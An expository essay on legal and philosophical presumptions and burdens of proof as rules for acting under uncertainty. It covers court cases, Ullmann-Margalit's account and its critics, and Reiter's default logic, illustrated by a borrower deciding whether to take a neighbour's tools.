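# Default presumptions and burdens of proof as rules for acting under uncertainty

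## Presumptions, burdens of proof and the two ways to be wrong

A presumption is a rule that tells people to proceed as if something were true until there is sufficient reason to think it false. A burden of proof determines who must give that reason, and a standard of proof determines how strong it must be. People need such rules when they must act but cannot find out a fact on which the right action depends. Most of the vocabulary comes from law, because a court has to reach a verdict whether or not anyone knows what happened. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) reports the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's view that the phrase *onus probandi* ("burden of proof") goes back to Roman law, where the side making an allegation had to prove it. Discussions of presumption outside the courtroom usually start from the nineteenth-century archbishop Richard Whately,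 who held that a claim with a presumption in its favour "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it". *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) gives an example from ordinary life. If a friend fails to turn up for coffee, one will presume, and probably should, that the friend forgot, rather than that the friend meant to humiliate anybody.

Suppose someone is mending a fence before a storm and needs a saw and a drill from the neighbour's unlocked shed. The neighbour is on a long flight and cannot answer the phone. Some weeks ago the neighbour waved towards the shed and said "help yourself", but may have meant only the firewood stacked against its wall. Either the neighbour gave permission to use the tools or did not, and the borrower cannot find out which before the storm arrives. Waiting for an answer is also a choice, because it means leaving the tools where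 they are.

Two possible choices and two possible states of the facts make four outcomes:

| | The neighbour consented | The neighbour did not consent |
|---|---|---|
| **The borrower takes the tools** | Correct action: the fence gets mended with the neighbour's blessing | Mistaken action: the borrower uses another person's property without permission |
| **The borrower leaves the tools** | Mistaken restraint: the fence stays broken although the neighbour had said yes | Correct restraint: the neighbour's property stays where the neighbour wants it |

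Mistaken action is acting as if consent were present when it is absent, and mistaken restraint is holding back as if it were absent when it is present. A criminal trial has the same structure, with guilt in the place of consent. Justice John Marshall Harlan explained in his concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970) that a court can convict an innocent person, which is a mistaken action, or acquit a guilty one, which is mistaken restraint. The two errors hurt different people, and they are not equally easy to notice. The neighbour will probably see that the saw has moved, but a borrower who mistakenly held back may never learn that the fence fell down needlessly.

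### Permission in fact and permission on the evidence

"May the borrower take the tools?" can be a question about objective permission or evidence-relative permission. Objective permission depends on the actual facts, whether or not anyone knows them. If the neighbour meant the tools, the borrower has objective permission, even if he remembers the conversation only vaguely. Evidence-relative permission depends on the evidence the borrower has when he acts.

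Objective and evidence-relative permission usually go together, but a person can have either one without the other. Suppose a note on the shed door, in what looks like the neighbour's handwriting, invites the borrower to use anything inside, but a teenager forged it. The borrower has evidence-relative permission but not objective permission. If instead the neighbour told the borrower's daughter that the tools were free to use, and she forgot to pass it on, the borrower has objective permission but no evidence of it.

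Objective permission matters afterwards, when the neighbour comes home and wants an explanation. But although "Take the tools if and only if the neighbour consented" is a correct rule, nobody standing in front of the shed can follow it. Courts are in the same position. In a dispute about past events, Harlan wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winship* decision, the person deciding the facts cannot get unassailably accurate knowledge of them and can only form "a belief of what *probably* happened". So the law tells juries to convict when the evidence of guilt reaches a certain strength, which they can check, rather than whenever the defendant is guilty.

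Evidence alone does not settle what to do. A half-remembered "help yourself" is weak evidence of permission, and the borrower still has to know whether it is enough. When the evidence is thin or evenly split, a presumption determines which way to act. A borrower who follows a sensible rule on the available evidence can still take tools that the neighbour never offered. The borrower would be mistaken but not at fault, and the neighbour could still fairly ask them to replace a damaged drill bit.

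### The parts of a presumption

The California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 600* defines a presumption as a fact that the law requires a court to assume once someone has established another fact in the case. The established fact is the triggering fact, and the assumed fact is the presumed fact. (Legal writing has several names for each. For instance, the California Supreme Court uses "evidentiary" or "basic" for the first and "ultimate" or "elemental" for the second in *People v. McCall* (2004).) A textbook section on vLex, a legal research service, uses the stock example of a mailed letter. Once a party proves that someone mailed the letter (the triggering fact), the court assumes that the addressee received it (the presumed fact).

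The California definition adds that "a presumption is not evidence", even though most mailed letters do arrive. Under the code, an inference is a conclusion that a court *may* reasonably draw from a fact, while a presumption is one that the court *must* work with until something displaces it. Whately made a similar point when he denied that a presumption means "a preponderance of probability" in favour of a claim. If the custom on the borrower's street is to treat tools as off limits until their owner has clearly offered them, the borrower can act on that custom without knowing any more about the conversation by the shed. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who put presumptions into a formula linking the triggering fact to the presumed one, likewise treated them as rules for proceeding with a decision without changing what one believes.

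A presumption is also harder to set aside than a mere assumption. *Presumptions in argument* (Godden, 2011) distinguishes the two by what happens when somebody objects. People should drop an assumption at the slightest challenge, because nobody has undertaken to defend it, whereas with a presumption the burden falls on the objector.

Rebuttal is evidence strong enough to stop a presumption from applying in a particular case. If a letter is presumed to have arrived, for example, the addressee might show that a fire destroyed the sorting office on the night the letter went through it. The amount of evidence needed varies from rule to rule. Under the California Legislature's *2009 California Evidence Code*, the holder of legal title to a property is presumed to be its full owner, entitled to all its benefits, and an opponent can rebut this "only by clear and convincing proof", which is a demanding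 standard.

### Burdens and standards

"Burden of proof" is ambiguous because it covers two different duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the obligation to present evidence at a given point in the proceeding. The burden of persuasion determines "which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced".

These duties need not fall on the same party. In some American jurisdictions, according to vLex's *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a defendant who pleads self-defence must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. The presumption about the letter works similarly in American federal courts. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 301* (1975), a presumption in a civil case requires the other side to produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it at the start, unless a statute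 or another rule provides otherwise. An addressee who denies receiving the letter must therefore offer some evidence, and a sender who has to prove receipt must still persuade the court. In California, some presumptions shift only the duty to produce evidence, while others also shift the burden of persuasion.

*Schaffer* comes close to a controlled experiment on the burden of persuasion. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, thought the public school's plan for him was inadequate. They sent him to a private school and asked the school district to pay for it. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then decided that the burden belonged to the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme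 Court eventually put the burden back on the party seeking relief, here the parents.

The Court added that very few cases end in such a tie, which is a fair caution against giving the story too much weight. The caution holds best where the winning side needs to be only slightly more convincing than the other. If the party with the burden must be far more convincing, it will also lose many cases in which it had the better evidence.

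The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. American courts use three main standards, and the U.S. Supreme Court explained where each applies in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). The default in civil cases is preponderance of the evidence, which means that a fact is more probable than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard for unusual civil cases, such as those to end a parent's rights over a child or take away a person's citizenship. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. None of these phrases includes a number, although some theorists have tried to supply one.

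In *Winship*, the choice among them decided whether a child lost his liberty. A New York judge found that a twelve-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The boy's lawyer objected that the proof did not go beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed but replied, "Our statute says a preponderance, and a preponderance it is." The boy went to a training school for eighteen months, a term the state could extend until he turned eighteen. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the higher standard applies to children charged with acts that would be crimes for an adult. For the borrower, the corresponding question is whether a vague remark is enough or whether the proof must be something like a text message naming the saw and the drill.

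### Presumptions that nothing can rebut, and presumptions that need no trigger

Lawyers also speak of conclusive presumptions, which no evidence can defeat. Under the UK Parliament's *Children and Young Persons Act 1933*, as it now stands in England and Wales, courts must conclusively presume that no child under ten can be guilty of an offence. Even excellent evidence that a particular nine-year-old planned a theft and understood that it was wrong makes no difference. Although worded as a presumption, the provision has the same effect as a rule that children under ten cannot commit crimes. vLex's *§ 5.10. Key Points* accordingly classes conclusive presumptions as substantive rules of law, and Godden and Walton say that they are not presumptions in the normal legal sense. That seems right, because a rule for acting under uncertainty has to allow for evidence that resolves the uncertainty.

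Some rebuttable presumptions apply only once a particular fact is established. Under the UK Parliament's *Presumption of Death Act 2013*, which covers England and Wales, the High Court must declare a missing person presumed dead once it is satisfied that nobody has known the person to be alive for at least seven years. The court can also make the declaration on other proof that the person has died. The presumption of innocence, by contrast, applies from the start, without the defendant having to establish anything. Rescher calls presumptions of this kind "standing presumptions".

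The presumption of innocence can be put in the same form as the presumption of death. The argumentation theorist Hans Hansen, whose example Godden and Walton reproduce, reasons that everyone accused of a crime is to be presumed innocent, that Olsen has been accused, and that there is therefore a presumption that Olsen is innocent. The logic is fine, but the accusation plays a different part from the seven years of silence. Long silence is some reason to think that a person has died, whereas an accusation is no reason to think that a person is innocent and, if anything, suggests guilt. The presumption of innocence rests on a judgement about how bad it is to punish the wrong person. A rule that the neighbour's tools are off limits until the neighbour agrees is also a standing presumption, and it applies even if the borrower finds no padlock or warning sign.

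### Who pays for the error

A presumption does not help establish the facts, and the Presumption of Death Act makes this unusually clear. If the court is satisfied that a person has not been known to be alive for at least seven years, but is "not satisfied that the missing person has died", it must still make the declaration and fix the death at the end of the seven-year period. The family needs a date so that a widow can remarry and an estate can pass to the heirs, and the Act sets one without implying that missing people tend to die on that day.

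The UK Parliament also provided for cases in which the missing person comes back, and its rules determine who bears the loss from the mistake. The High Court can revoke the declaration, but this does not revive the marriage. People who acquired property because of the declaration keep it unless the court makes a further order, which after five years it can do only in exceptional circumstances. Anyone who bought such property from the heirs in good faith is protected. An insurer who paid out a lump sum should get the money back if the facts justify it, and before paying, the insurer may require the recipient to take out a policy against that possibility. Much of the loss therefore falls on the person who returns. Without the presumption, a loss would instead fall on families who could neither bury nor divorce someone who really was dead.

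Standards of proof distribute losses in the same way. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a standard serves to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants". A preponderance standard splits that risk roughly evenly, which suits two private parties arguing over money. In his *Winship* opinion, Harlan explained that it would not suit a criminal trial because, although fewer guilty people would go free, far more innocent people would go to prison.

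The borrower's choice of rule has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the borrower wrongly presumes that there is no permission, the fence falls and the borrower bears the loss. If the borrower wrongly presumes that there is permission, the borrower uses the saw and the drill against the wishes of a neighbour who was on a plane and had no say.

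## Ullmann-Margalit's account of the presumption rule

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's "On Presumption" (1983) addresses both how a person who must act under uncertainty should proceed and why they should adopt one rule rather than its opposite. Later writers on the subject tend to either build on the article or argue with it. She began with legal examples because she thought lawyers used the word "presumption" more precisely than others do. Her aim, as quoted in Matida's *El derecho como punto de partida al concepto filosófico de presunción* (2016), was to "import the notion of presumption from the law into philosophy", not to advise lawyers.

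### The formula and the instruction

Ullmann-Margalit's formula for a presumption is

pres(P, Q)

where P is the triggering fact and Q is the presumed fact. Capital letters stand for kinds of fact and small letters for particular instances of them, as Mendonca explains in *Presunciones* (1998). In her main example, P is a child's birth to a married woman and Q is the child's legitimacy, on which an inheritance might depend. Then p is the birth of one particular boy, Adam, to a woman who was married at the time, and q is Adam's being legitimate. One can read the formula aloud as "P raises the presumption that Q".

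The formula means that, given p, a person whose decision depends on q must proceed as if q were true, unless or until there is sufficient reason to believe that q is false. Suppose the husband of Adam's mother has died and a court has to divide his estate. The marriage and birth certificates establish p, so the court gives Adam a legitimate son's share without requiring proof of who fathered him. If a cousin then shows that the husband spent the whole year before the birth on a ship in another ocean, the court has sufficient reason to believe that q is false and must stop relying on the presumption.

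The "unless or until" part is the rebuttal clause. According to Godden and Walton, only information that bears on whether q is true can satisfy it, and a stronger presumption takes stronger evidence to rebut. The cousin's being much poorer than Adam does not count. (The cousin can also attack p, for instance by showing that the couple married after the birth, in which case the presumption never arises.)

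The instruction applies only to people who are deliberating about what to do and cannot finish without an answer about q. The court needs to settle Adam's parentage before it can divide the estate, whereas a villager who is only curious about it can leave the question open indefinitely.

### Proceeding without believing

There is a presumption that children born in wedlock are legitimate, and Adam was born in wedlock, so there is a presumption that Adam is legitimate. Ullmann-Margalit deliberately stopped short of concluding that he is legitimate. In a passage that Matida and Godden both quote, she wrote that the rule "neither requires nor entitles one to believe that q", where q is here the claim that Adam is legitimate. It entitles the judge to treat q as true in order to finish deciding about the estate, even if the judge privately suspects the lodger.

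Part of the reason for this insistence comes from James Bradley Thayer, a nineteenth-century American scholar of evidence whose influence Matida detects in the article. Thayer held that the law has no rules for conducting logic, so it cannot order a judge to draw an inference, but it can give one fact the legal effect of another. Under the presumption of legitimacy, for example, birth to a married mother has the same legal consequences as legitimacy unless someone rebuts the presumption.

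Many presumptions also rest on grounds that do not justify belief. The harm a child suffers from a mistaken finding of illegitimacy is a good reason to treat Adam as the husband's son, but it is not evidence of who his father was. A judge who proceeds on q to avoid that harm makes a defensible choice about which mistake to risk, but believing q for the same reason would be wishful thinking. Ullmann-Margalit later called believing a proposition "holding true" and proceeding on it "holding as true".

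### Why have a presumption, and why this one

Ullmann-Margalit justifies presumptions in two stages. She starts with a person who must make a decision now, but the information it depends on is missing or contradictory. A presumption lets the person decide anyway. She calls presumptions "a method of extrication, one among several". Other methods include tossing a coin or asking somebody else to decide.

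This justifies having some presumption, but not one presumption over another. A presumption that children born in wedlock are illegitimate would end a court's deliberation just as fast as the presumption that they are legitimate. A presumption also favours one side before anyone has heard the case, so whoever adopts it owes the other side an explanation. The second stage of the justification provides that explanation. Ullmann-Margalit allows three kinds of consideration at this stage, and a single presumption can rest on more than one of them.

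One justification for a presumption is probability. If Q usually accompanies P, proceeding on Q will usually be right, and demanding separate proof would waste time. For example, most people who have been missing for seven years are probably dead. But Ullmann-Margalit denies that probability can justify a presumption by itself. As Matida explains the point, a known frequency is good advice for someone making a decision, but each judge could be left free to use or ignore it. Turning it into a rule that binds every judge requires the further judgment that some mistakes are worse than others.

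That thought belongs to her second kind of consideration, values. *On the Differences Between Practical and Cognitive Presumptions* (Bodlović, 2020) gives a simple case. Anne and Jim are about to leave the house, and a fairly reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 50%. The forecast supports "it will rain" and "it will not rain" equally, so they can't use it to decide which to presume. But getting soaked and falling ill is worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing, so they should presume rain. With Adam, values and probability support the same rule. Most husbands are the fathers of their wives' children, and Matida notes that before DNA tests the presumption also gave children a secure place in society.

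The third kind is procedural. Ullmann-Margalit's example is the legal presumption that a railway company was negligent when a passenger is injured on a train. She justifies it as a promising place to start the inquiry, the one that "will help the game along best". Her justification does not rest on a belief that railways are usually negligent, or only on a preference for wronging companies over wronging passengers. Mendonca reads the procedural ground more narrowly, as a question of which side can more easily produce evidence. That reading fits the railway example well, because the company employs the driver and keeps the maintenance records, while the passenger may know only that the carriage lurched.

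The three considerations can conflict. Suppose that nine out of ten defendants in some court are guilty. Probability then favours a presumption of guilt, but values favour a presumption of innocence, because punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Ullmann-Margalit regards values as the most important of the three, so she sides with the presumption of innocence. She accepts that a justified presumption can be false in most of the cases to which it applies, and holds that probability is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify one.

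Because this is only a ranking, a court cannot use it to determine how much worse one mistake must be than the other to outweigh long odds. Nobody would presume rain in a desert merely because wet clothes are unpleasant. A procedural ground can also override probability more readily when the presumption is easy to rebut. If most injured passengers had tripped over their own luggage, the presumption against the railway would often be wrong, but a company with good records could quickly rebut it.

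Ullmann-Margalit later explained what defending a presumption involves when she considered a presumption in favour of having more knowledge rather than less. In a passage from *Reasoning Practically* (2000), which a website reproduces as *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability*, she writes that to defend this presumption is to defend the belief that following it will give better overall results in the long run than following its opposite. This compares two policies over many cases, so one heir who turns out not to have been the husband's son does not show that the presumption of legitimacy was a bad one.

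### When a presumption is the right tool

If presumptions are only one way to resolve a stuck deliberation, someone has to decide when to use them. Ullmann-Margalit returned to this question fifteen years later with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) defines a second-order decision as the choice of a strategy for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them easier. It compares strategies by the effort each takes before and at the moment of decision, and by the mistakes each produces. The table applies this comparison to a presumption and its main alternatives.

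| Strategy | Effort beforehand | Effort at the moment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Presumption** | Usually high | Low, unless someone offers a rebuttal | Errors that nobody has the evidence to correct |
| **Firm rule** | Usually high | Very low | Bad results in cases the rule's makers did not foresee |
| **Delegation** | Low | High, but for somebody else | The delegate may be slow, biased or unwilling |
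| **Small, reversible steps** | Low | Low | Hard to plan around, and slow to change anything |
| **Judgement case by case** | Little or none | High every time | Effort mounts up, and people err under pressure |

A firm rule, in their terms, is a conclusive presumption. It leaves almost nothing to decide on the spot, but it gives the wrong result when a case arises that its makers had not imagined. A ban on dogs in restaurants, applied to the letter, keeps out a police dog looking for a bomb. Turning the rule into a presumption lets people correct such mistakes, but requires them to listen to arguments that a case is special. The presumption is worthwhile if the mistakes are serious or common and the special cases are fairly easy to recognise. A firm rule works better when there are thousands of decisions to make, when staff change often, or when people need to know exactly what is forbidden,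 as they do with the definition of a crime.

A rule with a list of exceptions does the same job as a presumption only if the person deciding knows whether an exception applies. Suppose a rule reads "leave other people's tools alone, except when they have agreed to lend them". A borrower who doesn't know whether his neighbour has agreed can't tell whether the exception applies. He can still follow a presumption that reads "treat the neighbour as not having agreed until you learn otherwise". Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call the distinction subtle, but it is probably the most useful point in their essay for anyone who has to act without knowing a relevant fact.

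Delegation suits people who lack knowledge or do not trust themselves, and who have someone better placed to ask. If the neighbour's sister lives next door and knows his habits, the borrower should ask her before resorting to a presumption. But choosing and monitoring a delegate also takes effort, and delegating can be unfair. Their example is a husband who leaves every decision about the house and the children to his wife. A presumption is better when no trustworthy delegate is available, when other people need to plan, or when a good default is easy to frame.

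Small steps are best when information is poor, conditions are changing, and a mistake might set off consequences nobody can foresee. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, a later version of the essay, describes computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked people to solve the problems of a simulated region by drilling wells, immunising children or improving the care of cattle. Most of them caused a disaster. The few who succeeded moved in small, reversible steps. A presumption would have served them badly, because setting a default in advance requires knowing roughly which errors are likely and which are grave. Still, small steps are also biased towards leaving things as they are. A court that deals with discrimination one narrow ruling at a time, for example, allows much of it to continue.

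Judging every case on its merits would be best if thinking took no time or effort and never went wrong. It may still be best for a rare and momentous choice, such as whether to start a war, along with plenty of thought in advance, but it is absurd for the hundredth question about a borrowed drill. Sunstein also recommends presumptions for some problems of self-control. A person might presume against eating fudge brownies but allow a rebuttal on special occasions, when they look amazing. This seems optimistic, because anyone whose will is weak enough to need the presumption will think it is rebutted on most evenings, so a firm rule would be safer.

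The general advice is to keep the combined drawbacks of deciding and of error as low as possible. Sunstein warns against treating this as a calculation anyone could carry out, because boredom, money, guilt and injustice have no common unit. The essay also fixes a weakness in the 1983 article. If judges are poor at estimating frequencies, or have a thousand similar estates to divide, a reliable frequency and the effort saved may be enough to justify a binding rule, even if neither mistake is worse than the other.

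### Norms, statements and acceptance

Mendonca mainly objects that Ullmann-Margalit wavers between two readings of her formula, pres(P, Q). Sometimes she treats it as a statement that a presumption exists, and calls it propositional. At other times she treats it as an instruction to proceed. The difference matters because a statement about a rule does not justify anyone's decision. A tourist can truthfully say that French law contains a presumption of legitimacy without having any duty to presume anything. Such a statement is also neither true nor false until one specifies the legal system.

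Mendonca therefore holds that the reasoning about Adam does not justify giving him a share of the estate. The judge has to use the rule, not just report it, so the opening premise should be that one *must* presume a child born in wedlock to be legitimate. It follows that one must presume Adam legitimate, and "Adam is legitimate" can then serve as a premise in deciding who inherits. In Mendonca's replacement formula, which includes the rebuttal clause, it is obligatory to presume Q if someone has proved P and nobody has proved that Q is false. *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality* (2006) likewise objects that pres(P, Q) omits contrary evidence and the possibility of defeat.

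These criticisms apply more to Ullmann-Margalit's notation than to her account. The instruction she attaches to the formula is plainly a command, and it states the rebuttal clause explicitly. Her wording also has an advantage over Mendonca's, because "sufficient reason to believe" can be more or less demanding from one presumption to the next, and some presumptions give way to evidence that falls well short of proving Q false. Mendonca's "obligatory" suits judges, and he limits his analysis to legal presumptions. Aguiló Regla, in *Presumptions, Legal Argumentation, and Defeasibility*, distinguishes "it is presumable" from "it must be presumed" and connects legal rules with the second phrase. When a friend misses coffee, "it is presumable that she forgot" sounds about right, since no authority has ordered anyone to presume it.

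Mendonca agrees more with Ullmann-Margalit about belief. He thinks that "proceeding as if" needs a clearer analysis and finds one in the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's notion of acceptance. To accept a proposition is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise. Belief aims at truth, and people cannot adopt or drop beliefs at will. If they could, they could decide to believe something false, which they cannot do. Acceptance, by contrast, is voluntary and can vary with the context. A judge can accept that Adam is legitimate when dividing the estate and have no opinion on the matter outside court. Supposition is also voluntary, but it doesn't commit anyone to act.

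The one strict requirement on acceptance is consistency, so nobody may accept both a proposition and its negation in the same context. The Napoleonic Code could violate this requirement. It presumed that a child was conceived in a marriage if the birth came more than 180 days after the wedding, or within 300 days after the husband's death. If a widow remarried soon after her husband died and gave birth 200 days after the second wedding, but within 300 days of his death, both presumptions applied with equal force and the child had two legal fathers.

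Some French jurists assigned the child to the second husband, as a penalty for marrying a woman who was still in the legal period of widowhood. Others held that the presumptions cancelled out and left the judge to weigh the evidence. A third group let the child choose, and most French courts took that view until a statute settled the question in 1972. Mendonca concludes that a presumption is part of a procedure for reaching decisions and carries no information about the world, so people should judge it by how well the procedure works. The case supports Ullmann-Margalit on belief, since no reasonable judge could have believed what the two rules jointly required. It also shows that the formula provides no way to choose between conflicting presumptions.

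### Presumptions without a triggering fact

Matida doubts that Ullmann-Margalit's account fits the law. The formula always includes P, the fact that raises the presumption. But the presumption of innocence, the most famous legal presumption, is a standing presumption and needs no such fact. Neither does the presumption that a statute is constitutional. Matida also questions how anyone could identify the core of the legal concept without first surveying how lawyers use the word.

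Adam must at least produce a marriage certificate to benefit from the presumption, whereas a defendant is presumed innocent without producing any evidence. Matida concludes that presumptions without a triggering fact give a greater advantage to the people they favour.

Mendonca suggests repairing the formula by replacing P with a tautology, something true in all circumstances, so that the presumption always applies. This preserves the formula's form, but P no longer limits when the presumption applies. Matida offers Ullmann-Margalit a better defence, which is that a philosophical concept need not match every legal usage. Outside the courts, a presumption is meant to give someone a justified suggestion about the facts, and it may be sensible to require a triggering fact. The objection therefore succeeds against her description of the law but does limited harm to the rest of her account. Both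 stages of her justification apply to the presumption of innocence without changes.

### Do presumptions also guide inquiry?

Ullmann-Margalit wrote, "Presumption rules belong in the realm of praxis, not theory". Nicholas Rescher disagreed, and Matida sides with him. Rescher complained that some writers treat presumption as "merely an action-guiding device". On this view, there are also cognitive presumptions, which serve knowledge, because even people who only want to find things out need starting assumptions. A scientist, for example, assumes that instruments are reliable and earlier results are sound, and revises these assumptions when better ones turn up.

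Bodlović accepts both kinds but argues that they are less alike than Rescher supposed. In his example of a cognitive presumption, Andy looks out of the window and sees his cat in a tree. His wife Jane, a radical sceptic, replies that his senses might be deceiving him. If Andy had to prove his senses reliable before relying on them, he would need further evidence, then evidence for that, and so on without end. Presuming that his senses are reliable prevents this regress. Anne's presumption of rain instead allows her to leave on time. Bodlović adds that the two kinds differ in the structure of their justification, and that the same evidence will not always defeat both.

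If he is right, Ullmann-Margalit's account can survive as an account of practical presumptions, and her mistake would be to have applied it to all presumptions. But practical presumptions are not entirely separate from questions of belief. Her judge needs no belief about whether Adam is legitimate in order to presume that he is, but must stop presuming it on acquiring sufficient *reason to believe* the opposite. Following the rule well therefore requires good epistemic judgement, and a judge who cannot tell strong evidence from weak will follow it badly, however good the reasons for adopting it.

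### What people owe one another

The argumentation theorist Fred Kauffeld thinks that, in ordinary life, people presume things because somebody is obliged to make them true. If Jones announces that the game begins at seven, others may presume that he has made a responsible effort to speak the truth, because he would face their resentment if he had not. The presumption rests on a relation between Jones and his listeners. Ullmann-Margalit's account involves no such relation, only a person who must decide, the odds, and how serious each possible mistake would be.

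Ullmann-Margalit's category of values may be broad enough to include this, since a mistake can be bad because it breaks faith with someone. Godden, who discusses Kauffeld's view at length, simply adds social considerations to the list of possible grounds. He also doubts that an obligation can support a prediction. He and Walton give the example of a soldier who has a duty to raise the flag at dawn but often oversleeps. In one sense, people may still presume that he will raise it, because they are entitled to hold him to his duty. But anyone who needs to know whether the flag will be up should not count on it. Under Ullmann-Margalit's rule, the soldier's record is sufficient reason to believe that the flag will not be up, so the presumption no longer holds, though he is just as much to blame for oversleeping.

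## How a presumption is applied, blocked and defeated

Ullmann-Margalit's formula links a triggering fact to a presumed fact, but it doesn't show how a person reasons from one to the other, or how a new fact undoes that reasoning. Computer scientists worked on this problem in the 1970s because they wanted programs to cope with incomplete information. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) proposed a logic in which later observations can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable when drawn.

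### Running a presumption as a default rule

A default rule has three parts, which the lecture notes *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* call the prerequisite, the justification and the consequent. A presumption in this form is

P : Q / Q

which means "if P is established, and Q is consistent with what is known, conclude Q". The prerequisite P is the triggering fact. The Q after the colon is the justification, which nobody has to prove. It only has to be free of contradiction. The last Q is the consequent, the presumed fact.

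Suppose a landlord posts a notice to a tenant. The rule is

Mailed : Received / Received

and the only known fact is Mailed. The prerequisite holds, and nothing known implies that the notice failed to arrive, so the landlord may add Received. No other rule applies. The finished set of conclusions, which Reiter calls an extension, contains Mailed, Received and whatever follows from them.

Now add the fire at the sorting office, where "¬" means "not" and "→" means "if … then":

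Burned  
Burned → ¬Received

These two statements imply ¬Received, so Received is no longer consistent with what is known and the rule has no effect. With this added information, the landlord can no longer conclude Received, and the new extension contains Mailed, Burned and ¬Received.

The consistency check must cover the finished extension, not just the starting facts, because another rule might supply ¬Received later. Under the definition in *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning*, one therefore proposes a set of conclusions, applies every default that the set does not contradict, and checks whether the result is the same set.

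Classical logic cannot withdraw a conclusion in this way. If a conclusion follows from some premises, it also follows from those premises plus any others, because adding premises does not invalidate any step of the proof. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Given the rule "if mailed, then received", the mailing still proves receipt when the fire is added as a premise, while the fire proves non-receipt. Classical logic can derive any statement from that contradiction. One could write the exceptions into the rule ("if mailed, and there was no fire, no theft and no flood, then received"), but the landlord would then have to rule out each exception before concluding anything, which the presumption was meant to spare him.

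Reiter's rule is cruder than Ullmann-Margalit's in one respect, because only a contradiction stops it, whereas hers can be rebutted by sufficient reason to believe that the presumed fact is false. A witness's vague memory of smoke near the sorting office does not contradict Received. Somebody must decide whether such testimony justifies adding ¬Received to the known facts, and default logic contains no test for that.

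### No proof of consent and proof of no consent

Many databases follow what *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) calls the closed world assumption, under which a positive statement counts as false if there is no proof of it. People read railway timetables the same way. If no train is listed at 3.15, they conclude that there isn't one, and this is safe because the railway lists all its trains. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the general condition that the rules for a statement must cover every case in which it is true. The case of the borrower's neighbour doesn't meet this condition, because nobody keeps a complete list of what the neighbour has agreed to.

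Let C stand for "the neighbour consented to the use of the tools". Then ¬C means that he did not consent, while ∼C means only that C cannot be derived from what is known. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added ¬ to logic programs because programs with only ∼ could not deal directly with incomplete information. A program with both can distinguish between a neighbour who said yes, one who said no, and one whose answer is unknown.

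Suppose the residents of a street share a spreadsheet of lending permissions, and the cell for the neighbour's saw is blank. Software that turns the blank into ¬C will report that he refused to lend it, which may be false. People will also stop asking him, because they will think the question is settled. The result also depends on how the column is labelled. If the spreadsheet records refusals instead of consents, the same blank becomes "did not refuse", and a badly written program will treat that as permission. The residents know equally little in both cases, yet they get opposite instructions, and nobody has considered which mistake would be worse.

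A presumption of non-consent starts from ∼C and tells the borrower to proceed as if ¬C, but it does not record a refusal. Similarly, *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) says that an AI system deciding civil cases should recognise when an issue is "unproven" and apply the burden of proof, rather than force a finding from insufficient evidence.

### Gaps in the rules and gaps in the facts

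Two maxims look a lot like presumptions: "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" and "whatever is not permitted is forbidden". Legal theorists call them closure rules because they close gaps in a body of rules by settling whether acts the rules don't cover are permitted or forbidden. A criminal code usually follows the permissive maxim, so people can be punished only for what the law forbids. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses might follow the restrictive one and let staff perform only the listed procedures.

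The maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted is less informative than it sounds. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Norm and Action* (1963), distinguished two senses of "permitted". An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if, in addition, the authority has considered it and decided to allow it. If a street's only rule is a ban on blocking driveways, keeping bees there is weakly permitted. It becomes strongly permitted if the residents then vote to allow it. The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin applied a similar distinction to the maxim in *Normative Systems* (1971). If "permitted" means weakly permitted, the maxim is true but uninformative, since it means only that whatever is not forbidden is not forbidden. In the strong sense, it means that the rules contain a permission for every act they do not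 ban, which is false wherever the rules have gaps. A legislature can still enact the maxim, but it would be adding a norm rather than stating a truth of logic.

The two senses are easy to confuse because "bees are permitted" can be used either to report what the rules contain or to grant a permission. Mendonca mentions that von Wright once used a single notation for norms and for statements about norms, but eventually accepted that each needs its own logic.

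Neither closure rule helps the borrower, because the rule about tools has no gap. It forbids taking another person's tools without the owner's consent, but the borrower doesn't know whether the owner consents. If he reasons that he may take the saw because nobody has forbidden it, he confuses the absence of a known refusal with the absence of an applicable rule. Alchourrón and Bulygin called a missing fact of this kind a gap of knowledge and said that presumptions and burdens of proof exist to deal with it, so even a complete legal code would need them.

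### Blocking, destroying and undercutting

Mendonca describes two strategies for stopping a presumption. A party can block it by showing that nobody has proved the triggering fact, or by proving that fact false. A party can also destroy it by proving the opposite of the presumed fact. The tenant blocks the presumption of receipt if the landlord's only witness saw a bundle of envelopes go into the box but cannot say whether the notice was among them. Proof that the fire kept the notice from arriving destroys the presumption. In Reiter's terms, blocking removes the prerequisite, while destruction contradicts the justification.

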